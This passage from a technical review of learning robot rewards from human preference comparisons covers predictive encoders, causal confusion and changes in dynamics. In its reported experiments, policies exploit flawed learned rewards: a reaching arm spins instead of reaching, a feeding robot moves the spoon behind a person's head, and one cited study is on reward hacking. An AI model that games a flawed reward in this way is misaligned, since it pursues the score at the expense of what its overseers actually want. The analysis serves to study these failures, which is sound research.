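Features that predict the next state help a reward model only if they include what the teacher judges by. Suppose a self-driving car reaches a red light on an empty road. Its next position depends on the steering wheel and the pedals, not on the colour of the light. An encoder can therefore predict the car's motion perfectly without representing the colour, which the reward model needs to tell a good clip from a bad one.

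### Which prediction objectives keep enough

*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) works out when this kind of loss can happen even with ideal training. It describes each objective as maximising a mutual information $I(X;Y)$, which measures how much knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. Here $Z_t$ is the representation of the state at time $t$, and $A_t$ is the action.

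| Objective | Quantity to maximise | Enough for every reward? | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | $I(Z_{t+1};\,Z_t, A_t)$ | Yes | Pure noise |
| State only | $I(Z_{t+k};\,Z_t)$ | No | Whatever a single action sets |
| Inverse | $I(A_t;\,Z_{t+k}\mid Z_t)$ | No | Whatever the agent cannot control |

A representation keeps enough information if, whenever it gives two states the same code, each action has the same optimal long-run value in both. Maximizing the forward objective meets this condition because it preserves everything in the current state that is relevant to future states. The return depends on those future states, so the representation predicts it as well as the full state does.

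The two failures also appeared in a simple game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. Rakelly and colleagues trained encoders on 50,000 random transitions, froze them and trained agents on the features. The inverse encoder represented the fruit poorly because the paddle can't move it. In another version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch anything. One action sets the gripper, so its current position doesn't predict its next one, and the state-only encoder's error on the gripper's position was about chance. The forward encoder retained information about both the fruit and the gripper, and agents trained on its features did at least as well as agents that learned directly from the images.

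This favors REED's contrastive loss, which receives the action and resembles the forward objective. The distillation loss resembles it less. The forward quantity equals $H(Z_{t+1}) - H(Z_{t+1}\mid Z_t,A_t)$, where $H$ is uncertainty. The first term rules out collapse, and the distillation loss has no counterpart to it.

However, the guarantee has demanding conditions. The reward must depend only on the state, and the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. The data must cover every state, and training must find the true maximum. At that maximum, the encoder would keep the traffic light, because a light that is red now will probably still be red a fraction of a second later. Real encoders have limited capacity, and their training stops well short of the maximum. The guarantee also covers only which information the encoder keeps, and a linear head may still be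 unable to read that information.

### The same outcome with more effort

If a robot arm keeps pushing a button that is already all the way in, nothing moves, so the next state is the same at a fifth of its torque as at full torque. Someone who has to replace worn-out buttons will still prefer the gentler push.

The encoder can predict perfectly while giving both pushes the same features. Merging pairs this way helped in the example with 1,000 state-action pairs, but here it would make the preference impossible to learn. Rakelly and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this case, because a reward for low effort depends on the action.

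The problem is probably less common than it sounds. When a robot moves freely, different torques produce different joint velocities, so an encoder needs the torques to predict the velocities. The problem arises mainly when the robot is touching objects or at its joint limits, or when the inputs leave out velocities. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, PREC's predictive encoder helped most on the hopper and the walker, the two robots for which the scripted users' preferences included energy efficiency. This is some indirect evidence, but those preferences also included other criteria, so the result doesn't isolate effort.

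An obvious remedy is to give the reward head the raw action alongside the encoder's output. The number of labels this requires depends on how it's done. If engineers suspect that effort matters, they can supply the total squared torque as one extra input, which adds one weight to the 257 in REED's linear head. A linear head couldn't measure effort from the raw torques, because it would treat a hard push to the left as the opposite of a hard push to the right, when both take effort. A hidden layer of 256 units could learn the square, but with the walker's 30 raw inputs, such a head has about 8,200 weights to learn.

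### Features that stay the same all episode

Now suppose that the arm must put a block in the left bin when a lamp is red and in the right bin when it is blue. The lamp keeps its colour for the whole episode and does not affect how the arm moves, so the same movements are right in one episode and wrong in another.

The distillation loss is the same whether or not the representation includes the lamp's colour, because a feature for the colour would be perfectly predictable. With the contrastive loss, the outcome depends on where the 24 candidates come from. If they all come from one episode, the colour can't help to identify the true next state. If they come from 24 different episodes, the colour eliminates about half of them, which lowers the loss from $\log 24 = 3.2$ to $\log 12 = 2.5$. A floor pattern unique to each episode would bring the loss close to zero even if the representation included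 no features of the arm.

*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) reports this takeover in an experiment with a dot that moves around a square. The action gives the dot's displacement, and after training, a linear layer is used to predict the dot's position from the features. The encoders ignored a background that changed at random in every frame, and their features still encoded the dot's position. When the background stayed fixed within each 17-frame sequence, the features no longer did so, even with a million training sequences and separate tuning for each noise level. Adding a second dot that never moved also made the results worse.

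The failure affected both a contrastive loss and a loss that prevents collapse by requiring features to vary across the batch. An encoder that only copies the background satisfies both losses. Its features never change within a sequence, so they are trivial to predict, and they differ between sequences, so they pass every check for collapse.

Whether a feature counts as constant depends on the time step. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) describes a finding by Karmann and colleagues that a world model for the video game Pong kept the slowly changing score and suppressed the ball. A feature that barely changes in one step is very easy to predict, so predicting further ahead, as REED does with Meta-World images, can change which features the representation keeps.

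Sobal and colleagues suggest giving the encoder the differences between frames, which removes a fixed background. But this would also remove the lamp, and they warn that useful background would disappear. PREC's encoder has a similar weakness because it predicts the change in state, and the change in the lamp's colour is always zero.

Even if the representation keeps the lamp's colour, a linear head also needs a feature that combines the colour with the bin. Let $c = \pm1$ denote the colour and $b = \pm1$ the bin, so that the reward is $cb$. Over the four combinations, the best weighted sum of $c$ and $b$ gives both a weight of zero, so the head needs the product $cb$ as a feature. The prediction loss can be minimised without this feature because the lamp doesn't affect the arm. Unless the encoder happens to compute it anyway, it has to be learned by fine-tuning on the comparisons.

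### Predictable motion that nobody cares about

Clouds drifting behind a walking robot are easy to predict but irrelevant to its gait. *When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker, Kastner et al., 2024) models such a distraction as a second process that runs alongside the task and contributes no reward. Each eigenvalue of the combined process measures how predictable a feature is and equals the product of one eigenvalue from each part.

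For example, suppose the robot has one informative feature with eigenvalue 0.6 and the clouds have three, with eigenvalues 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. Each process also has the constant feature, with eigenvalue 1. The combined list begins 1, 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6. In Voelcker and colleagues' linear analysis, training tends towards the features with the largest eigenvalues, so an encoder with room for four features would learn the constant and the three cloud features but not the robot's. If the clouds were noise, independent from one frame to the next, their eigenvalues would be 0 and the robot's feature would come second.

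Knowing the action helps, but not always enough to raise the robot's score above those of the cloud features. If the robot's eigenvalue is 0.9 under one action and 0.3 under another, its action-conditioned score is the average of their squares, 0.45. Even the least predictable cloud feature, which does not depend on the action, scores 0.64.

In experiments with five small Atari-like games, Voelcker and colleagues added either random noise or two copies of another game, played at random, to the input. Random noise did less harm, and predicting embeddings gave a small advantage in some games with it. The extra games completely prevented learning in several cases, and no method had a clear advantage with them.

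They also compared predicting embeddings with predicting the next observation, which matters for how REED uses its encoder. As an extra loss alongside value learning, predicting embeddings did better in three of the five games. When the prediction loss alone trained the encoder, predicting observations worked much better, and predicting embeddings failed to learn anything relevant in several cases. A frozen dynamics-aware encoder is also trained by the prediction loss alone. REED does adjust its encoder using preference comparisons, but if each round overwrites those adjustments, the encoder is in nearly the same position as a frozen one.

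Levy and colleagues show that a change in one part of a scene can make an encoder describe another part worse. Their images contain four pictures, A to D, which the encoder must describe with only three numbers. Pictures A and B sometimes copy each other from one frame to the next, and so do C and D. When the researchers made D copy C more reliably, the features described C and D better and A and B worse, although A and B behaved exactly as before. In a camera-based reward model, a more regular background could therefore keep the features from capturing a gait that an identical encoder had represented well in another setting.

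Their explanation treats features as a set. Among the sets $S$ that fill the encoder's capacity, ideal training chooses the one whose current values $Y_t(S)$ tell most about its own next values:

$$S^* = \arg\max_{S}\; I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big).$$

This formula does not include the teacher's interests. One way to bring them in before any reward exists is to ask people which behaviours are similar, as SIRL (similarity-based implicit representation learning) does. People judging whether two walks look alike will presumably ignore the clouds, so an encoder trained to match their judgments can ignore them too.

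Similarity judgments also take up people's time. A question that shows three clips and asks which two are most alike has three possible answers, so each answer gives at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits, compared with one bit for a preference comparison without ties. Similarity judgments don't show which walk is better, so preference comparisons are still necessary. Collecting similarity judgments makes most sense when several users or tasks can share the resulting features, because each then needs only enough comparisons to weight features that already matter to people.

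All of this matters mainly for rewards learned from cameras, since the walker's state inputs contain no scenery.

### Small, rare and unpredictable events

Suppose a robot arm knocks a glass once in every 1,000 steps. A person might reject a whole clip because of it. But if mispredicting such a step lowers the cosine similarity by 0.5, the average loss rises by only 0.0005. The contrastive loss may not change at all, because the arm's posture is usually enough to identify the true next state.

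The comparisons also provide little information about the glass. Fifty comparisons show 100 clips of 50 steps, and about five of those clips would contain a collision. If the encoder has no feature for the glass, one has to be learned from those five clips. Choosing clips by disagreement won't necessarily find more of them, since the predictions of three reward models that all fail to account for the glass will tend to agree on such clips.

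An event can also be frequent and important but impossible to predict. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) studies this case in a toy environment. The agent sees 12-by-12 images of a pattern that moves predictably. A small patch in one corner randomly takes one of two values at each step, and the agent earns a reward when its action matches the patch.

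After training on 20,000 transitions, a linear classifier could read the patch from the encoder's features 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Conditioning on the action raised this to 52%. The representation hadn't collapsed, and an encoder trained to reconstruct the image kept the patch perfectly. Rakelly and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply here because the reward depends on the action as well as the state.

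Pendharkar attributes the loss to unpredictability, and in a second environment the encoder did keep the patch when its value stayed constant. But in the main experiment, the action-conditioned encoder dropped the patch (51%) even when the agent's own action switched it and so made it predictable. This is puzzling because in theory the encoder should tend to keep such a feature, and Rakelly and colleagues' forward encoder did keep the gripper. Details of training, such as the kind of protection against collapse, evidently matter too.

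Levy and colleagues found that an encoder can keep an unpredictable feature if that feature helps predict others. They added a light to two pictures and chose its colour randomly at every step. The more often the light determined which picture would change next, the more accurately they could read its colour from the encoder's features.

This is less reassuring for preferences than it sounds. By their accounting, representing the light adds one bit of unpredictability at each step and removes at most one bit by helping to predict other things. A fixed background adds none, so the light can at best tie with it when the two compete for space in the representation. On the empty road, nobody reacts to the light, so representing it doesn't help predict anything else.

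Giving the encoder more features is the easiest remedy, but Pendharkar found that going from 16 to 1,024 only raised accuracy from 51% to 56%. More features help when the encoder has too few dimensions, but not when the loss can be minimized without the missing feature. By the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rule, the number of labels needed also grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, unless most of the new features hardly vary. With several teachers, extra features can also expose the preference cycles that Dong and colleagues describe.

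Reward labels worked much better. Pendharkar trained the encoder on prediction and reward together and varied how many of the 20,000 transitions had a reward label.

| Share with a reward label | Labelled transitions | Accuracy on the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 72% |
| 2% | 400 | 77% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 100% |

Pendharkar calls this label-efficient, which is fair for an agent that receives rewards automatically. For a human teacher, 400 labels is already eight times REED's smallest budget. These labels are also more informative than comparisons, because each gives the exact reward of a single step, while a comparison gives one answer covering 100 steps. Recovering a missing feature by fine-tuning on comparisons could therefore take far more than 400 answers, even in a world this simple. It would also cancel much of the reduction in feedback that motivated the encoder.

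Labels about one feature can improve how an encoder represents related features. Levy and colleagues trained their encoder to reconstruct picture C as well as to predict, and it then often described picture D better too, because D copies C. It sometimes described pictures A and B worse. The researchers ran each setting only once, so the results are only a hint that fine-tuning on one feature can help or harm others that the comparisons never mention.

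### Preferences about the past

A reward model that scores one state-action pair at a time can't represent a preference about order. Suppose a teacher wants a robot to alternate its feet, and each state-action pair records only which foot lands. The sequences left-right-left-right and left-left-right-right contain the same pairs, so the model gives them the same total reward. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives each sequence a 50% chance of being preferred, however many comparisons the teacher makes. A preference for smooth motion has the same problem, because jerkiness depends on the difference between successive actions.

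The current state often contains information about the past. A walker's posture and velocity, for example, reveal a good deal about its last step. PREC's per-step reward worked fairly well for its scripted users even though they cared about regular gait, which is a property of a whole segment. But if a robot waiter shouldn't offer the same guest a drink twice, the current state may not show which guests it has already asked.

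Hidden state causes similar trouble. A camera may not show whether a closed bottle is full, although a teacher who filled it knows. Echchahed and Castro's survey describes the two usual remedies for incomplete observations, which are to give the network the last few observations together or to give it a memory that carries over from step to step. Neither helps if the information never reached the sensors.

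A reward network needs many more labels if it must learn to interpret a window of observations from labels alone. Ten steps of the walker's inputs make 300 numbers, which increases the weights in a first layer of 256 units from 7,680 to 76,800. A memory trained by prediction avoids the need for these extra labels because it learns from unlabelled transitions. DROPJ's driving reward takes such a memory as input. But a predictive memory keeps what helps to predict the next observation, and it may not keep whether the guest has already declined a drink. If engineers know what the teacher cares about, recording it explicitly adds almost nothing to the network's input, for example one extra number for the foot that landed last.

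A transformer can also take earlier steps into account when it scores each step, and weight the scores differently when it adds them up. Verma and Metcalf object that this makes the reward model more complex and ties it to one architecture. Kim and colleagues point out that PREC could use such a model in place of its per-step reward.

The policy needs the history as well. If the reward depends on the last foot and the policy's input doesn't show which foot that was, the same action in the same apparent state will sometimes earn a reward and sometimes not. In REED and PEBBLE, changing only the reward model would leave the agent unable to act on what the teacher wants.

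### Does a world model attend to what people attend to?

Hindsight PRIOR depends on a more specific assumption about prediction and preference: that people notice the same steps a transformer uses to predict the next state. Verma and Metcalf argue that people pay attention to only parts of the behaviour they judge, and that the steps that best summarise a clip are the ones that help predict how it continues.

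Exceptions are easy to find. If an arm closes a drawer and knocks a cup off the table and out of view, the cup has no further effect on the arm. The transformer can give that step little weight, even though it may be all a person remembers about the clip. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that their method depends on this assumption and that different people may find different steps important.

They inspected clips from Atari games and Meta-World and found that the steps the transformer used overlapped considerably with those that mattered to the task. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for instance, the transformer picked out steps in which the character lines up for a jump. They also gave simulated teachers a fixed error rate on a task where the arm opens a window. Hindsight PRIOR did better with 20% of the labels wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong.

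None of this tests the assumption about people. The simulated teacher sums the true reward over all steps with equal weight, so it doesn't attend to some steps more than others. The good results show that the transformer's weights help recover rewards that programmers wrote, but not whether the weights would help with a person who keeps looking at the cup.

The simulated teachers used to test REED have the same limitation. The walker's true reward depends on its posture, height and speed, which an encoder also needs in order to predict the next state. Preferences computed from that reward can't reflect objections to a worn button, a lamp of the wrong colour or a drink offered twice. The benchmarks therefore exclude most of the failures in this section, and REED's results on them provide little evidence about how often people care about something its encoder has dropped.

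Kim and colleagues leave real preferences and physical robots to future work. Verma and Metcalf plan to compare the steps their transformer identifies as important with the ones people focus on. DROPJ used comparisons made by people but wasn't tested alongside an ordinary encoder, so its results can't show whether predictive features suit human preferences. Metcalf, Sarabia and two colleagues address the broader question of synthetic feedback in a 2024 paper, *Can you rely on synthetic labellers in preference-based reinforcement learning? It's complicated*.

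A simple first test with people could collect comparisons of existing clips, fit one reward model on a predictive encoder and another on an ordinary network, and check which better predicts held-out answers. With 100 held-out answers, the standard error of an accuracy near 70% is about five percentage points. Asking people to give a reason for each choice would add a few seconds per answer and would reveal whether the wrong predictions concern effort, the goal, the past or something unanticipated.

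## New policies and changed dynamics

A reward model that predicts held-out answers well can still produce a bad policy, because those answers concern the same kind of behaviour as the labelled clips. Training moves the policy away from that behaviour and towards whatever the model scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. A change in the robot or its surroundings causes a different problem, because features trained to predict the old effects of actions may then give the wrong reward.

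### High accuracy, bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks on 52,326 simulated comparisons per task. They then trained new policies on the frozen rewards for a million steps.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
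| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, a two-jointed arm should move its fingertip to a target. The policy trained on the learned reward instead folded the arm and spun it. It earned a predicted return of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward, so it was optimising the learned reward well, but that reward was wrong. In the feeding task, most training runs approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward movement in that direction, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

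In this failure, called *causal confusion*, the learned reward relies on a feature that merely accompanies what the teacher wants. In the reaching data, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward. Suppose the true reward is minus the distance to the target, $-d$, and the model learns $-d + 0.1v$, where $v$ is the arm's speed. If speeds in the labelled clips never exceed 2, the error is at most 0.2 per step and rarely changes which clip gets the higher predicted reward. But an arm spinning at speed 30, one unit from the target, gets a predicted reward of 2, while an arm resting on the target gets 0. REED's tanh would reduce the 2 to 0.96, but the spinning arm would still rank higher.

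Training the encoder to predict the next state would probably not prevent this error. When Tien and colleagues removed the joint angles and velocities from the network's inputs, the reaching policy improved drastically. An encoder needs those inputs to predict where the arm will be next, so training with REED's objective would keep information about them in the representation, and the linear head could give it weight.

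Collecting new labels during training didn't solve the problem either. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old data, and updated the reward and the policy. Test error stayed low, but the policy still performed poorly. Penalising the policy for leaving the labelled data made the results worse.

The half-cheetah running task was less vulnerable to causal confusion. Its learned reward was misleading with 780 comparisons but roughly correct with 7,140. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the true reward depending almost entirely on forward speed. REED's locomotion tasks also have fairly simple rewards, so results on them may understate how often causal confusion would occur in other tasks.

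### Training a second policy on the same reward

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested whether a reward learned alongside one policy also works for a policy that starts from scratch. Their method resembled PEBBLE without its exploration phase. They gave it 2,000 comparisons on the half-cheetah and varied how long the original policy and the reward trained together, from one to eight million steps. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each.

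Longer training improved the original policies but made the new ones worse. The labelled segments came mostly from good running when training lasted eight million steps, but covered the range from bad to good more evenly when it lasted one million. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward from the longer training over-fits to good running and gives poor guidance to an untrained policy. Longer training had no such effect in a small grid world.

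They also studied a grid of 20 by 20 cells divided into two rooms, where the agent should stay in the inner room. The original policies rarely left it, so the labels hardly constrained the reward outside, and single networks sometimes assigned high rewards to outside cells. Some new policies sought out these cells and earned almost no true reward. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The networks' errors differed, so averaging reduced the falsely high rewards. REED's ensemble of three may give some of the same protection, though its members share unlabelled data and a prediction objective.

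A reward that works for retrained policies may still fail if they train for much longer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct flawed rewards for traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic policy. New policies trained on the corrected rewards with different random seeds came close to optimal on all three. On glucose monitoring, however, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for substantially more steps than were used while correcting the reward, so the researchers recommend keeping the number of steps the same.

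### What more unlabelled transitions can fix

REED's encoder trains on the whole buffer, including the robot's early clumsy movements, so it should have reasonable features for the states that a new policy visits first. If a new action leads to an outcome that the teacher has already judged, the reward can carry over. This may partly explain why REED's frozen rewards trained new policies better than PEBBLE's did. REED also queries the teacher early in training, so its labels should be less concentrated on good behaviour than those in McKinney and colleagues' longest runs. Nobody has repeated their experiment with a predictive encoder.

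The reward model can't learn from unlabelled transitions how the teacher would judge a new outcome. In the spinning-arm example, training on more spinning would help the encoder represent a speed of 30 accurately, but the head would still multiply that speed by 0.1. Correcting that weight requires the teacher to compare spinning with reaching.

Another version of the problem occurs in the video game CoinRun, an example used in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024). The coin is always on the right during training, so an agent can learn to run right instead of getting the coin. Training the encoder on unlabelled play from levels with the coin elsewhere would give it separate features for running right and getting the coin. But if all the comparisons come from the original levels, either feature explains them. Selecting questions on which the three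 reward models disagree could help if the models happen to rely on different features and the program can choose clips from the new levels.

The timing of the questions also matters. On the walker, REED's comparisons run out before the middle of training, so they can't correct an exploit that the policy discovers later. Saving ten of the 50 comparisons for the end of training would be a simple precaution, though it would make the reward less accurate early on.

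### The same push on a slippery table

Now suppose the task stays the same but the dynamics change. A robot arm has to slide a cup to a mark 20 cm away, and the table ends at 30 cm. The teacher gives a reward of 1 for stopping on the mark, −1 for a fall and 0 for anything else. The reward model was trained on a wooden table. On a new table with half the friction, each push sends the cup twice as far.

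| Push | Result on old table | Learned reward | Result on new table | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 10 cm | 0 | 20 cm, on the mark | 1 |
| Medium | 20 cm, on the mark | 1 | Falls off | −1 |
| Hard | Falls off | −1 | Falls off | −1 |

After the dynamics change, a medium push sends the cup off the table, but the encoder's features for that push still represent a cup on the mark. The frozen reward therefore trains the robot to make that push, although the teacher's preferences haven't changed.

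A standard reward network has the same weakness, because it also computes the reward from the state and action alone. A predictive encoder may spread the error further, because it groups actions by their outcomes under the old dynamics, even where the teacher never compared them.

Changed dynamics would probably harm reward predictions less for a walking robot than in the cup example, where a single push decides the whole task. One time step changes the robot's posture and speed only slightly, so most of the reward depends on the current state, which the model receives as an input. A heavier torso would make the predicted next state slightly wrong at each step.

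### Rewards that depend only on the state

One way to avoid the problem is to leave the action out of the reward. A reward of −1 whenever the cup is on the floor remains correct on any table, and the policy learns by trial which push makes the cup fall.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this is guaranteed. They learned rewards from expert demonstrations, which many different rewards can explain equally well. In particular, one can assign any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and change the reward to

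$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards. This is called *potential shaping*. The agent gains $\Phi$ when it enters a state and gives it back when it leaves, so the best policy stays the same.

If the reward model receives only the state and action, it has to represent the shaping term as $\gamma\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s)$, where $T(s,a)$ is the next state under the old dynamics. After the dynamics change, the reward still adds $\gamma\Phi$ of the state the agent would have reached before, but the next step subtracts $\Phi$ of the state it actually reached. The terms then no longer cancel, so the best policy can change.

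Fu and colleagues prove that a learned reward works under all dynamics if both it and the true reward depend only on the state, and if it explains the expert's behaviour in an environment that meets a *decomposability condition*. The learned reward then equals the true one up to a constant. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and the condition is that chains of such links connect all states. Fu and colleagues also prove the converse that, when the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward that works under all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

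In the main test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and then its two front legs were shrunk and disabled. A new policy trained on the state-only reward turned the body around and crawled with the hind legs, scoring 130. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316, while copying the original running policy scored −59. When a wall in a maze was moved, rewards that also depended on the action encouraged the agent to take the old route, which was now blocked.

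When the dynamics don't change, leaving out the action can lower performance. On an unmodified half-cheetah, the state-only version scored 892 and the version with actions scored 1,840. A state-only reward also can't represent a preference for less effort. If people judge by regret, their answers reflect the optimal advantage of each action, which Fu and colleagues call a heavily "entangled" reward because it depends on the dynamics. A state-only model would fit those answers badly.

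### What comparisons can identify

Collecting more comparisons before the change would not necessarily help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what a learner could infer from unlimited data. If a teacher follows the Bradley-Terry formula and compares segments of every length, the answers determine the reward of every transition that can occur. The proof compares a single transition with an empty segment, whose return is 0. If the teacher prefers the transition with probability $P$, its reward is

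$$R = \log\frac{P}{1-P},$$

so a preference of 73% means a reward of about 1. REED compares only segments of equal length, which leaves at least an overall constant undetermined.

A perfect teacher can reveal less than a noisy one, because a noisy teacher's error rate shows how far apart two rewards are, while a perfect teacher's answers give only their order. Suppose a perfect teacher ranks three outcomes as worst, middle and best. Rewards of 0, 1 and 3 fit this ranking, and so do 0, 1 and 1.5. An even gamble between the worst and best outcomes is worth 1.5 with the first set of rewards and 0.75 with the second, so it is better than a certain middle outcome only with the first. Comparisons of longer segments can narrow the possibilities, but Skalse and colleagues show that some ambiguity can remain and can matter when the dynamics are random.

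Even unlimited answers don't determine the reward for transitions that can't occur. On the wooden table, for example, a medium push never sends the cup over the edge. If the reward model receives the next state as well as the state and action, it has to extrapolate the reward for that push ending in a fall. The result might be right, because the training data includes other cups falling, but the comparisons don't guarantee it.

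REED's reward does not take the next state as input, so the answers on the old table determine the reward for a medium push. That reward is 1, which is correct on the old table but wrong on the new one. More comparisons from the old table would only increase the model's confidence in that value.

Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger negative result for learning from demonstrations. If rewards may depend on the next state, a learned reward can explain the demonstrations perfectly and still have any expected value for the state-action pairs whose dynamics have changed. Fu and colleagues rule out such rewards by allowing dependence only on the state, so the two results are consistent.

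### Retraining the encoder without new labels

With dynamics-aware rewards, the robot can push cups on the new table and retrain the encoder on what happens, without answers from the teacher. However, the old reward head may not work with the retrained encoder.

Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the features, $P$ the linear layer that predicts the next embedding, and $w$ the weights of the reward head. For any invertible matrix $M$,

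$$(PM^{-1})(M\phi) = P\phi.$$

Retraining could therefore multiply the features by $M$ and adjust the predictor to compensate, without changing the prediction loss. But the head would then compute $w^\top M\phi$ instead of $w^\top\phi$. If two features swap places, for example, a reward of 1 can become 0. Starting from the old weights makes a complete swap unlikely, but the loss doesn't prevent gradual drift.

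A modified design would keep the head valid. The head would read the predicted next embedding, and engineers would freeze the state encoder, which defines what the embeddings mean. They would retrain only the layers that combine state and action, using a loss that matches the whole embedding. (REED's loss compares only the directions of two five-number summaries.) On the slippery table, the prediction for a medium push would change from a cup on the mark to a fallen cup, to which the head already assigns −1. The old head would then fit under three conditions:

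- The reward depends only on the next state.
- The earlier comparisons covered the outcomes that now occur.
- The frozen state encoder still distinguishes those outcomes.

Refitting the head on the old comparisons can do harm, though it seems simpler. The teacher liked a clip with a medium push because the cup stopped on the mark. The retrained encoder represents that push as a fall, so refitting would train the head to reward falls. REED refits its reward this way every round. To use old labels safely, the program should compute the reward from the next states recorded in the old clips. It should also stop training the policy on old transitions, which show the wrong consequences for each action.

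New labels may still be necessary when the dynamics change, as with the disabled ant. The change can make a new kind of movement optimal, such as crawling with the hind legs, and a teacher who judged only running may have preferences about crawling that the earlier comparisons never covered. If the teacher judges by regret, the optimal advantages also change with the dynamics, so even familiar movements may need new comparisons.

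### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Training a new policy is the most direct test of a reward, but it is slow and can be dangerous on a real robot. If the policy performs poorly, the fault may also lie in the learning algorithm rather than the reward. An alternative is to measure the distance between two rewards directly. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this distance should be zero when the rewards differ only by potential shaping, because they have the same optimal policies.

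A 2020 method called EPIC removes the shaping from two rewards, then computes $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the resulting rewards. It removes the shaping by averaging rewards over transitions between arbitrary pairs of states. Some of these transitions are impossible, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, and a learned reward is unreliable on them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces DARD, a version of EPIC that draws the next states from a model of the dynamics.

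They tested both measures on a reaching arm. One reward network learned from numerical labels and another from comparisons. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward, measured on transitions from random behaviour.

| Reward learned from | DARD distance | EPIC distance | Return of a policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical labels | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

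A policy trained on the true reward achieved a return of 82.4. EPIC gave the worse reward the smaller distance from the true reward, while DARD ranked the two correctly. But the DARD distances differ only slightly despite the large gap in returns, so a small distance is weak evidence that a reward is safe.

DARD could serve as a check after a change in dynamics. Engineers would fit a dynamics model to the new transitions and use DARD to compare the reward before and after retraining the encoder. A large distance would suggest that the two rewards would produce different policies, though it wouldn't show which reward matches the teacher. The result would also depend on the transitions used for the comparison. Using EPIC, Tien and colleagues found that a larger reward network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the labelled data, but further from it on the states that the trained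 policy visited.

DARD may work poorly on REED's tasks. Wulfe and colleagues warn against using it when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards. This happens when rewards are smooth and time steps are short, as they are in the walker task. *STARC* (2023) adds that rewards on impossible transitions can still influence DARD, and that there is no proof that a small DARD distance limits how badly a policy can do.

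### Errors in a learned simulator

In designs that plan inside a learned dynamics model, such as DROPJ, MoP-RL and UBP2, a policy can exploit errors in the dynamics model as well as in the reward model. If the dynamics model wrongly predicts that a robot can pass through a wall, a planner may choose that route however accurate the reward is. Comparisons can make this worse, because a teacher who judges success may prefer the clip that reaches the goal sooner by going through the wall.

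Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, ask a different question: which of two simulated clips is more physically realistic? They keep the Bradley-Terry formula but replace a segment's summed reward with the log-probability that the dynamics model assigns to it,

$$\ell(\sigma) = \sum_t \log \hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Each answer then trains the dynamics model. The program concentrates its questions on starting states where an ensemble of dynamics models disagrees, because exploitation is most likely there.

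With 1,600 simulated answers, RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in a 10-by-10 maze from 87.6% to 97.2%. The same number of answers about evenly sampled starting states raised it to 93.2%. The gap was smaller in 20-by-20 mazes, where RENEW reached 94.9% and even sampling reached 93.2%. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the accuracy of the dynamics model, so these figures don't measure how much better a robot would plan with it.

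A dynamics model learned from answers alone needed about a million of them to match or beat one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. When a robot can safely try its actions on the new floor or with the heavier body, updating the dynamics by recording what happens takes far less data, and the teacher's time is better used comparing behaviour that has never been judged.
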